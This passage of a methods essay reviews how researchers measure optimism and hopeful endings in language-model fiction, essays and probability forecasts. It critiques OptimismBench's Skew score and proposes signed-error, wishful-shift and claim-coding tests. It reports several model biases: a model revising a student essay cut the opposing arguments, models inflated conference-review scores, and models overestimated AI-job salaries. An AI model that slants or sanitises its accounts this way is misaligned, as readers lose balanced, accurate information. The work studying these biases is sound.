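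Later versions of the package also offer a discrete cosine transform, which keeps the slow trends without forcing the ends of the curve to meet. It can still flatten an abrupt turn in the last sentence. Smoothed curves are useful for illustration, but the lift should be calculated from the unsmoothed scores, and it is worth checking whether it holds under two or three definitions of the ending.

### A hopeful tone is not a prediction

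Passage A's last sentence gets +2 for saying that society "can" build a future that benefits everyone. Changing "can" to "will" would turn the sentence into a prediction but leave the score at +2, because neither word is on the list.

If SO-CAL's rule about modal verbs covers "can", it would discard the point for "benefits". The score would then better match the sentence's prediction but be a worse measure of how hopeful the sentence sounds, so no single score can measure both.

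A researcher needs three separate records: the tone of the wording, the valence of the events, and the probability that the writer gives to good outcomes. These invented sentences show how they can differ:

| Sentence | Tone | Event | Probability of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society can build a future that benefits everyone. | Hopeful | Good | Not stated |
| There is a 5% chance of a wonderful new age of shared prosperity. | Hopeful | Good | 5% |
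| Unemployment will stay below 6% until 2030 (90%). | Dry | Good | 90% |
| Unemployment will exceed 10% by 2030 (60%). | Dry | Bad | 40% |

The second sentence has the warmest wording in the table but the lowest odds for the good outcome. To score events separately from tone, a researcher can list them in plain words and ask raters how good or bad each would be if it happened. Neither tone scores nor these ratings show whether the stated odds are too optimistic, so that needs a separate test.

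### GPT-4's happy endings

The best-known evidence that models favour happy endings comes from fiction. For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 plot summaries of recent English-language films from Wikipedia. They left out famous films, which GPT-4 might have memorised, and changed the names. They gave GPT-4 each film's reworded title, opening situation and genre, and asked it to write its own plot summary.

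Sixteen people with a background in English or story analysis labelled 440 of the summaries, three people to each. They chose from seven arcs that describe the main character's fortunes. These four show the difference best:

| Arc | Shape | Human summaries | GPT-4 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riches to rags | Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to riches | Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |
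| Man in a hole | Fall, then rise | The most common arc | More than half |

The other three labels were Icarus (rise, then fall), Cinderella (rise, fall, rise) and double man in a hole (two falls, each followed by a rise). Gradual falls and Oedipus arcs, which both end badly, made up 23.9% of the human summaries but only 3.0% of GPT-4's. The annotators agreed reasonably well on the arcs (kappa of 0.62), and labelling errors can't easily explain differences this large.

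The paper also measures valence sentence by sentence. GPT-4 suggested three adjectives for the main character's emotions in each sentence, such as "anxious" or "relaxed". The researchers looked these up in NRC-VAD, a word list with valence scores from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. GPT-4's stories were more positive than the human ones, and the gap grew from the midpoint to the end. This is weaker evidence than the arc labels because GPT-4 chose the adjectives for its own stories.

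Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have pushed the model towards a positive, helpful tone, but they didn't test this by comparing the model before and after that training. The GPT-4 version they used dates from June 2023, so the percentages are of historical interest.

### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find the same positive lean in fiction, although none of those below repeats the count of arcs on current models. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science-fiction stories and found them significantly more positive in model-written stories than in human-written ones. Science fiction is probably the genre closest to AI scenarios, but a story with positive relationships can still end badly for its characters.

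*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) studied stories that people and models wrote together. The models followed the human writers' emotional tone but made it more positive. If this carries over to forecasts, a gloomy question would get an answer that is gloomy, but somewhat less so than the question.

In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested models' story preferences without having them write a story. Six models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, planned a story by picking from 200 short descriptions of possible events, settings, characters and styles, 20 of them in the main version of the task. They chose events that turn the story in a positive direction 2.06 times as often as the number of such events on the list would predict. The models couldn't see which events were labeled positive, so the label can't have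 influenced their choices. However, the study measured what models picked for a plan, not what they wrote, and a positive turn can come anywhere in a story.

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, used the same task to measure how consistently each model chooses. They ran it 160 times for each model and type of instruction, and compared pairs of runs with the Jaccard similarity:

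J(A, B) = number of items in both selections / number of items in either

Two random selections of 20 would share about two items, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. With basic instructions, GPT-5 averaged 0.31, or about nine shared items, while Alibaba's Qwen model averaged 0.08, or about three. GPT-5 therefore has strong habits in planning stories, but the score doesn't measure whether those habits are hopeful.

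In an extra experiment, *Narrative Landscape* told GPT-5 to be a hopeful writer in some runs and a cynical one in others. The model was about equally consistent under both instructions but chose very different items. Similarly, a researcher who found that a model's forecasts resemble each other would still have to check whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

### Endings that readers can predict

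A hopeful ending is more suspicious if it would have appeared whatever came before it. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, have a method that could help test for this, although they designed it to measure tension in fiction. A language model reads a story one sentence at a time and, after each sentence, writes 100 guesses at the ending. A second model checks each guess against the rest of the story. The share of wrong guesses is the no-rate:

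No-rate = guesses that don't match / 100

When at least 80% of the text was visible, the average no-rate was 0.61 for fiction from the *New Yorker* and 0.22 for stories by ten leading models. Two collections of amateur stories averaged 0.31 and 0.38. A language model made the guesses, and it could find other models' stories easier to predict than a person would, which may explain part of the gap. In one check against human readers, the rank correlation between no-rate and the readers' ratings of tension was 0.66, but the check used only six stories, so this could easily have happened by chance.

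A tragedy can be as predictable as a happy ending, so a low no-rate doesn't show that a story ends happily. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) distinguishes readers who have no idea what will happen from readers whom the story has misled, but a high no-rate could come from either group. A hundred scattered wrong guesses and a hundred identical ones would both give a no-rate of 1.

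Endings can also be open or closed. In *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which covers eight model sizes from four families, model-written characters were more likely to reach a definite conclusion, while most human stories left something about the character unresolved. Bakhshi's argumentative essays showed the opposite pattern, with many more of the models' essays than the experts' leaving the question open. Models' tendency in fiction may therefore reverse in argumentative prose, and forecasts resemble essays more than short stories.

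A version of the guessing test for forecasts would hide the last paragraph and have a model predict only whether it is hopeful, neutral or gloomy. If the model nearly always predicted "hopeful", even when the evidence in the forecast was bleak, and was usually right, the hopeful endings would look like a habit. Human forecasts on the same questions would need the same test, because reports by people often end with recommendations.

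Predictability doesn't measure whether the ending follows from the evidence. *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models* (Bissell, Paulin and Piper) includes both "predictability" and "post-dictability", which is whether an event makes sense in hindsight, among its six criteria for surprise. Passage A's ending would probably do well on predictability but badly on post-dictability, because nothing before it explains what the "careful choices" are or why anyone would make them.

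Judges should score whether an ending is stock separately from whether it is supported. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) uses a five-point scale for surprise that gives the lowest score both to an ending that was obvious from the start and to one that makes no sense. A combined score like this could hide the difference between a stock ending and an unsupported one.

### Positivity in essays and reviews

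*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) notes that research on models that write stories has paid less attention to non-fiction. The closest evidence to forecasts about AI comes from essays about self-driving cars. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 opinion pieces that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts, with and without the expert's comments, and counted emotional words with a standard list.

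In general revisions, the models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed any category by less than 5%. These counts mostly show that the writing became more emotional, although Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models recast arguments in more optimistic terms. For example, if a draft has 30 positive and 20 negative words per 1,000, increases of 45% and 31% bring them to about 44 and 26. The positive share of emotional words then rises only from 60% to 62%.

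The examples are more persuasive on this point than the counts. One student listed arguments for and against self-driving cars before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini's version cut most of the arguments against and ended by calling continued deployment "the responsible course". It kept the student's conclusion, but a reader would no longer learn why anyone disagrees with it.

Rewriting can also make a text less positive. *CLEAR* (2025) had Llama 3.1 improve argumentative texts and found that average sentiment fell slightly, from +13.2% to +11.4%. Nearly half of the texts became clearly more negative, and just over a quarter became clearly more positive. Llama 3.1 is an older model and the two studies measured sentiment differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

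*CLEAR* also shows why lift should be a difference rather than a percentage. The study divided each change by the original score, and the average change was +629% while the median was −15%. A text whose score rises from 0.01 to 0.10 has hardly changed, but the increase is 900%.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection program attributed to a human and one that it attributed to a language model. Scores were a full point higher on average in the reviews attributed to a model. Paper quality can't explain the gap, because both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who have a model write their reviews might also be more lenient. This result may be more relevant to forecasts than any count of cheerful words, because a review, like a forecast, commits the writer to a judgement.

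None of these studies scored forecasts about AI. The fiction results are only suggestive there, and the essays and reviews give mixed evidence.

### Words that mean something else in a forecast

Sentiment lists work badly on forecasts because many ordinary words in forecasts sound negative. The reassuring sentence "The risk of job losses is low" contains "risk" and "losses", which a list would count as negative, and perhaps "low" too. The warning "Advanced AI will give criminals powerful and effective tools" could score as positive because of "advanced", "powerful" and "effective". A trained classifier or an LLM judge should handle these sentences better, but that needs checking against human ratings of real forecasts.

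Lift partly avoids this problem, because words like "risk" that appear throughout a text affect the ending and the rest alike. But forecasts often change subject near the end, from what might go wrong to what people should do about it. Words such as "protect", "support" and "solution" then raise the ending's score even if the writer thinks the measures will fail. One could delete words common to the subject before scoring, or compare the models' lift with that of human forecasts on the same question. If both have a lift of 3, the models are probably following genre conventions.

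Event valence depends on whose interests count. Tian and colleagues could score the main character's feelings, but a forecast about office work has no main character. If Congress passes no law on layoffs, that could please employers and worry their staff. An LLM judge asked only whether an outcome is good will score it from one group's point of view without reporting which group. The prompt should name that group. For a forecast like passage B, it makes sense to score each event once for workers and once for employers.

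## Testing for optimism in stated probabilities

A forecast in dry prose can still give good outcomes too high a probability, and a tone score can't detect this. The Brier score can't either, because it squares the errors, so a probability 20 points too high worsens the score as much on average as one 20 points too low. A test for optimism has to keep the direction of the error and relate it to whether the outcome would be good or bad.

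*OptimismBench*, by Seonglae Cho and Adriano Koshiyama, is a direct attempt to test for optimism in stated probabilities. Its data are useful, but its main score doesn't measure optimism.

### What OptimismBench did

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. They asked the model for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate prompt, for the probability that the student does not. The scenarios contain no statistics, and they aimed for cases where a reasonable answer could fall anywhere between 20% and 80%.

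For each pair of answers they calculated

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and averaged the results. They interpret a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. They put each question to 16 models five to ten times and left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals. (Including those answers changed the scores by at most 1.3 points.) These eight models show the range:

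| Model | Developer | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

Fourteen of the 16 scores were positive, and none was close enough to zero to be a chance result. In the models that the researchers rechecked, scores changed little whether the scenario was about "a person", "you" or "a close friend". In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages. So Skew picks up a real difference between models, though these results don't show what that difference is.

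As a control, the researchers added 15 questions that stated the relevant rate, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and Skew was zero. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias appears only when a model has to work out a probability itself. The control shows that the models can calculate a rejection rate from a stated admission rate. But stating the rate leaves no room for optimism, so the control can't show that Skew would detect optimism elsewhere.

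The study also compared 11 chat models with their base versions, the models before developers train them as assistants. Skew fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It rose by 53.5 points in the one pair from Google's Gemma family and fell by 2.8 points in the one Mistral pair. Some of these comparisons are less reliable because the base models often gave unusable answers. Only about 11% of answers from the Mistral base model were usable, and about 60% of those from the two largest Llama base models.

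In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the sign of Skew depended on the task. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, Skew was negative for six of the seven, ranging from −69.6 to −13.2. When they rated the significance of opportunities and risks, it was positive for all seven, from about +16 to +42. The researchers interpret this as caution when recommending actions and optimism when weighing opportunities.

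### Why Skew doesn't measure optimism

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the two answers leaves this score unchanged. A model that gives success 80% and failure 40% scores +20, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 80%, even though the second model rates failure as twice as likely as success.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that the researchers did not record the answers to the negative questions in reverse. The formula would make sense if they had. In the example, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The researchers calculate 72 − (100 − 20) = −8 and call the pair pessimistic, although the first probability is more than three times the second. The paper's opening example has the same problem. In it, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance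 of failure, which produces a Skew of −15 and makes the model about twice as "pessimistic" as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Outcome the model thinks more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | +20 | Success |
| 40 | 80 | +20 | Failure |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Success |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | Success |
| 5 | 95 | 0 | Failure |

Skew measures how far a model's answers are from adding up to 100, so it can't show optimism by itself. The last two rows show that a very optimistic model and a very pessimistic one both score zero if their answers add up to 100.

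A positive Skew could come from a habit of giving a high number to whatever event the question mentions. Survey researchers call a similar habit in people acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for this bias and found that they leaned towards answering "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". Both results concern yes-or-no answers rather than percentages, but a model with either bias could get a large positive or negative Skew without favouring good outcomes.

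In the pilot, a Skew of −69.6 means that the model's ratings for the action and its alternative added up to about 30 out of a possible 200, so both ratings were low. In the other task, the models rated both opportunities and risks as significant, which is consistent because a new business can have plenty of both. It is unclear where those ratings came from, since the prompt in the appendix asks for three factors labelled positive, negative or neutral, not ratings from 0 to 100.

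Across 11 pairs of base and chat models, training as an assistant likewise changed how close the answers came to adding up. It brought Skew closer to zero in five pairs and moved it further away in six.

### Separating the good side from the bad side

Cho and Koshiyama partly deal with this problem by splitting Skew into two components:

Good side = average P(success) − 50

Bad side = average P(failure) − 50

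The researchers define classical optimism as a positive good side with a negative bad side. This definition is much better, but Skew is the sum of the two, so they partly or wholly cancel out in a classical optimist. The researchers recognise that GPT-5.4-mini's high Skew comes from inflating both probabilities, not from favouring success, but still count it among the 14 optimistic models.

The paper gives the two components for six models, which is enough to calculate a more useful number:

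Lean = (P(success) − P(failure)) / 2

Lean is how far the model's probability of success is from 50% after averaging its direct answer with 100% minus its stated probability of failure. Averaging cancels out a general habit of giving high numbers, because that habit raises the first figure and lowers the second.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
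| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −3.8 |

The paper labels Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 optimists and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a pessimist. But all three assign failure a higher probability than success, and Haiku and Gemini assign failure a slightly higher probability than Sonnet does. The differences are small and come from a pilot with five runs per question, so the exact order means little.

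Lean isn't a full measure of optimism either, because nobody knows the right answers to the scenarios. A 72% chance of passing may be right for a student who has attended most classes. Lean can show that one model's forecasts are more hopeful than another's for the same scenarios, but not which model's forecasts are too hopeful. To find that out, a researcher needs either real outcomes or a way to change how desirable an outcome is without changing the evidence for it.

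### Signed errors on events that have resolved

If the outcomes are known, the researcher can sort the predicted events into good and bad ones and calculate the signed error for each group:

Signed error = average stated probability − percentage of events that happened

Optimism = (signed error on good events − signed error on bad events) / 2

Suppose three models forecast the same 100 good events and 100 bad events. Fifty of the good events happen and 40 of the bad ones. All the figures are invented:

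| Model | Average probability, good events | Average probability, bad events | Error, good events | Error, bad events | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 60% | 30% | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Gives high numbers to everything | 60% | 50% | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Gloomy | 40% | 50% | −10 | +10 | −10 |

The hopeful model's average probability over all 200 events is 45%, and exactly 45% of them happened. Its optimism shows up only when good and bad events are averaged separately. Skew couldn't identify this model because skew doesn't depend on which answer describes the good outcome.

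The test needs events that happened after the model's training data ends, because the model may have learned earlier outcomes in training. Raters should decide which events are good, and for whom, before they know the outcomes. The test also needs many events, because with 100 in each group, an unbiased model could easily score anywhere from −7 to +7 by chance. Narrowing that range to ±2 would take over 1,200 in each group. A test of forecasts about AI would need even more, because a single recession or technical breakthrough could decide dozens of outcomes at once.

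The good and bad events should also happen at about the same rate. Suppose good events happen half the time and bad ones 10% of the time. A model that keeps its probabilities close to 50% might give the good events 50% and the bad ones 20%, for a score of −5. It would look pessimistic even though it had only avoided low probabilities.

#### Evidence from finance

Published studies of share prices and company earnings come close to this test, since higher numbers are usually good news for shareholders. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models' forecasts of short-term returns were too optimistic. A 2024 version of the paper found the forecasts optimistic compared with both past returns and the returns that followed. But the models also understated how large the biggest gains could be. A single optimism score would miss this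 difference between their forecasts of typical and best results.

A model's forecasts can be too optimistic because it lacks information, even if it has no preference for good outcomes. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) found in *When LLMs Go Abroad* that ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese companies were more optimistic and less accurate than those of the Chinese model DeepSeek. The difference in optimism disappeared when the researchers gave the models Chinese news about the companies. ChatGPT had probably seen less of that news, so its optimism seems to have come partly from missing information. According to the researchers' slides, the models were ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, both now old.

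Other results show no optimism. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast companies' earnings per share from their official filings. On average, the forecasts were at the 43rd percentile of professional analysts' forecasts. They fell below the analysts' whole range 35% of the time and above it 24% of the time. Telling the models what analysts expected raised the average to the 54th percentile but made the forecasts less accurate. However, analysts can be too optimistic, so forecasts slightly below theirs could still be optimistic.

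### Do models overestimate AI?

A model's forecasts about AI might also be biased in favour of AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models for this bias, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, mostly with reasoning off or minimal.

The models were first asked for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what kind of startup to found. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and was usually ranked first when it did. That prominence doesn't show that the advice is wrong, because AI might be a good answer to a question about the "most promising" investments.

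The salary test has something to check the answers against. The researchers took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs from US government records and matched them on occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. The models estimated the salary for each job, and the researchers calculated

Signed percentage error = 100 × (estimate − recorded wage) / recorded wage

The models' estimates were on average 11.0% above the recorded wage for AI jobs and 3.5% above it for other jobs. The gap of 7.5 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 6.2 to 8.8, and all 11 models overestimated wages more for AI jobs than for other jobs.

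They then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and kept the other details the same. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, whereas recorded wages were only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs in these pairs. This is good evidence that the title affects the estimate. It is less clear that the effect is an error, because the recorded figure is the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for the type of job, and not what the employer pays. If employers pay AI specialists more than the standard rate, some of the apparent bias could reflect real differences in pay.

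The models also estimated how many degrees and other qualifications university programmes awarded in a year. They overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than similar computing programmes, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 46%. About a third of the programmes had awarded none that year, so the researchers added one to every count before comparing the estimates. With counts this small, the percentage makes the difference sound larger than it is. For example, if two programmes awarded no degrees and a model guessed four for the AI programme and three for the other, the difference would be 25% (5/4) but only one graduate.

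Like the optimism test above, these tests compare models' estimates with recorded outcomes, but they sort the errors by topic rather than by whether the outcome is good. Overestimating AI can make a forecast more pessimistic. For example, a model that overestimates AI would give too high a probability to Passage B's prediction that AI agents will do most of the bookkeeping at large US firms, which would make its forecast gloomier for bookkeepers. In Kauk's study, the median model also gave an AI catastrophe a higher probability than the median AI researcher did, which does not suggest optimism.

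Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bojic and others, in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things people can). But someone can welcome a technology while doubting that it will arrive, so a positive attitude doesn't imply a high probability.

### Changing only what people want

Researchers can also test for optimism without waiting for outcomes, by keeping the evidence fixed, changing whether the event would be good or bad, and checking whether the model's probability changes.

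An outcome's desirability is often evidence of how likely it is, which makes optimism hard to test for. Suppose a model is forecasting whether a town council will approve a data centre. In one version of the question, the centre would bring jobs, and in the other it would drain the town's wells. The model should give approval a lower probability in the second version because councillors care about wells, so the difference would not be a sign of wishful thinking.

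A better test uses an event that can't respond to what people want. For example, a model could read some weather observations and estimate the probability of at least 5 mm of rain on Saturday. In one version, a donor has promised £1 million to a children's hospital if that much rain falls. In another, the hospital gets the money only if it doesn't. A neutral version leaves out the donation. Suppose the model gives these answers:

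| Version | Probability of rain |
|---|---|
| The hospital gets the money if it rains | 58% |
| No donation | 54% |
| The hospital gets the money if it doesn't rain | 50% |

Wishful shift = (58 − 50) / 2 = 4 points

The promised donation moved the estimate by 4 points towards whichever outcome helps the hospital. If a model gives 60% in all three versions, the donation hasn't affected its estimate, though the estimate could still be wrong about the weather. A general tendency to give high numbers would raise the estimate in every version, so it mostly cancels out when the versions are compared.

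The versions have to match closely, because one extra sentence of real evidence can hide an effect of this size. Cho and Koshiyama added a sentence of good or bad context to their scenarios, such as that the student had answered practice questions correctly. The good and bad versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

The model's role should stay the same too. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found an optimism bias in how models learned from feedback, but only when the prompt implied that the model was making the choices. The bias reversed for options the model hadn't chosen. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested for optimism by asking a model how likely a good or bad situation was for itself and for someone else. This is a standard test for people, who often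 expect better luck than others. It is of little use for forecasts of public events, because those happen to everyone.

A medical study comes closer to a matched test, although it changes the evidence itself. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then gave it matched evidence that the patient's breathing had worsened or improved. Strong bad news raised the estimated risk by 45 points on average, while equally strong good news lowered it by 26.

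Some of that difference could be arithmetic, since a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. The researchers therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, so a rise from 20% to 60% and a fall from 20% to 10% both count as 0.5. On this scale, the model still reacted more to bad news when the evidence was strong, by 0.16, but slightly more to good news when it was weak, by 0.03. This is mostly the opposite of optimism, though the result covers only one small model and a subject where doctors might want a model to err on the side of caution.

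A researcher could attach the hospital donation to a question about AI, such as whether US employment of bookkeepers will be at least 30% lower at the end of 2030 than in 2025. The donation wouldn't affect employment, so any shift in the stated probability would be wishful thinking. But a model's forecast might not change with an artificial stake like this and still understate the probability of mass job losses. To detect that bias, the researcher would need signed errors from resolved employment forecasts.

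## Measuring commitment to predictions

Researchers can calculate signed errors and Brier scores only for checkable predictions. They can measure a text's commitment by looking at what each of its claims rules out.

The prediction "Employment of bookkeepers will fall by at least 30% by the end of 2030" rules out every future in which employment rises, stays level or falls by less than 30%. "AI will change everything" sounds bolder, and a hedge count would classify it as certain, but it is hard to describe an outcome that would prove it wrong. If AI has changed only a few things by 2040, the forecaster can still say that the rest will follow.

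A claim made at 55% can be fully resolvable, meaning specific enough for independent judges to agree later whether it came true, even though it doesn't strictly rule out either outcome. The squared error is 0.20 if the event happens and 0.30 if it doesn't, so a single forecast at 55% reveals little about the forecaster. But if twenty unrelated predictions at 55% all failed, the forecaster would have to explain a result that had about a 1 in 9 million chance of happening if the forecasts were right. A cautious forecaster can therefore be highly committed, and high confidence doesn't guarantee any commitment.

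### Tetlock's complaint

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades collecting experts' political forecasts, complained that most public forecasts are too vague to score. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner discuss a 2010 open letter whose signatories warned the US Federal Reserve that its bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". The letter gave no date or rate of inflation, and "risk" could mean almost any probability. Inflation stayed low for years, but the signatories could still say it was coming.

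The same book discusses a 2007 remark by Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, that the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share. Whether this definite-sounding prediction was wrong depends on what counts as significant, and on whether the market is smartphones in the United States or all mobile phones worldwide.

Forecasting sites set the question before users make predictions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) gives an example from Good Judgment Open, where a user put the chance that Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before 1 October 2019 at 5%. Essays by chat models don't answer a preset question of this kind, so a researcher has to work out how much of each essay could be scored.

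### A coding procedure

Two people, called coders, can do this in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims with one event each. "Prices will fall and wages will rise" contains two claims, and a single verdict would hide a forecast that was half right.
2. Keep the claims about the future, including the vague ones. Drop descriptions of the present, recommendations and wishes.
3. For each claim, record the event, date, threshold, probability, conditions and what would count as failure. Leave a field blank if the text doesn't supply it.
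4. Decide, without consulting the other coder, whether the claim is resolvable. It needs an event, a date and a clear description of failure, plus a threshold if the event is a matter of degree.

A claim without a probability can still be judged true or false later, but it can't be given a Brier score. Identifying the predictions is harder in stories than in essays. For *AI 2027*, a story published in 2025 that gives dates for events in the development of AI, coders would have to decide which details are predictions and which only make the story more vivid.

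Coders also need to check what period a prediction covers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) has a language model write forecasting questions from news articles, and the prompt distinguishes "by" a month from "in" a month. A question about something happening by June 2028 covers the whole period until then, while one about something happening in June 2028 covers only that month. Coders should mark a conditional prediction void if its condition isn't met. For example, "If Congress does nothing, unemployment will double by 2030" is neither right nor wrong if Congress passes a law.

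Three figures summarise the results:

Resolvable share = resolvable claims / claims about the future

Resolvable density = 1,000 × resolvable claims / words

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The share and the density should be reported together, because a 2,000-word essay with a single, precise prediction has a share of 100% but a density of only 0.5 per 1,000 words.

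Kappa shows how much the coders agree beyond chance. Suppose they code 50 claims, each marks 20 as resolvable, and they agree on 42, or 84%. If both had marked 40% of the claims at random, they would have agreed on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.67.

None of these figures measures whether the predictions are worth making. A model could raise its share and density by adding many resolvable claims like "The United States will hold a presidential election in 2028 (99%)". One check is to compare each probability with a baseline, such as other forecasters' average, because a text whose probabilities never differ from the baseline adds little to what people already expect.

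### The two passages coded

Here is the procedure applied to the two invented passages from the first section:

| Claim | Date | Probability | What would count as failure | Resolvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI agents may transform office work | By 2030 | "may" | Nothing | No |
| A: Job losses could be significant, though others disagree | None | "could", according to some experts | Nothing | No |
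| A: Regulation will struggle to keep pace | None | "likely" | Unclear | No |
| A: Society can build a future that benefits everyone | None | None | Nothing | No |
| B: AI agents will do most of the bookkeeping at large US firms | 31 December 2030 | 75% | A share of half or less | After a definition |
| B: Employment of bookkeepers will fall by at least 30% | 31 December 2030 | 60% | A smaller fall, or a rise | Yes |
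| B: Congress will pass no federal law on AI-related layoffs | 31 December 2030 | 80% | Congress passes one | Yes |
| B: Most displaced bookkeepers will earn less in their next job | None | None | Unclear | No |

Passage A has a date but no testable event, so its resolvable share is 0 out of 4.

Passage B has three dated claims with probabilities, but one of them uses the phrase "most of the bookkeeping", which needs a definition. AI agents might enter 90% of a firm's transactions while its staff still spend most of their old hours checking the entries. The prediction would then come true if coders counted transactions, but might not if they counted hours. Under a strict reading, B has 2 resolvable claims out of 4, or 38 per 1,000 words. If the coders agree on a definition, it has 3 out of 4, or 57 per 1,000. A researcher should report the strict figure first, because the definition comes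 from the coders, not the forecaster.

The employment claim is also imperfect. Its date comes from the previous sentence, and it's unclear whether the claim would be true if employment fell by 35% in 2028 but recovered by 2030. Coders should record which reading they chose before anyone knows the outcome.

### Promises to investors

Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, used a similar procedure on the documents that companies file before they first sell shares to the public. Three annotators marked forward-looking claims in each of 50 filings, and the researchers kept the 5,066 passages that at least two of them had marked. For 1,000 of these, annotators also judged how easily later evidence could settle the claim:

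| Tier | Typical claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Directly verifiable | Launching a named product in a named country by a given quarter | 28.2% |
| Indirectly verifiable | Aiming to expand into international markets | 57.1% |
| Aspirational | Striving to revolutionise sustainable living | 14.7% |

The share of resolvable claims is 28.2% if only the first tier counts and 85.3% if the second counts too. Two research teams could therefore publish very different shares for the same text, so each needs to give examples of claims it accepted and rejected. The first tier is closer to the definition here, because "expand" has no exact meaning for judges to agree on.

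All three annotators chose the same label for 91.2% of the passages they had all marked. But those labels were for the topic of a claim, such as product or growth, so they don't show whether the annotators would agree on how verifiable a claim is, which is what matters for measuring commitment.

The annotators then looked for evidence in later filings. They judged 36.9% of the claims delivered, 29.6% partially delivered, 29.7% indeterminate, and only 3.8% not delivered or reversed. Under the study's rules, missing evidence doesn't prove failure, and a claim can't fail before its deadline. These rules are sensible, but they make it very hard for a vague promise to count as broken. The low failure rate may reflect loose wording as well as good performance. Most of the evidence also came from the companies themselves. The sample isn't typical either, because Kannan and colleagues chose filings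 with letters from founders or chief executives, which contain a lot of aspirational language.

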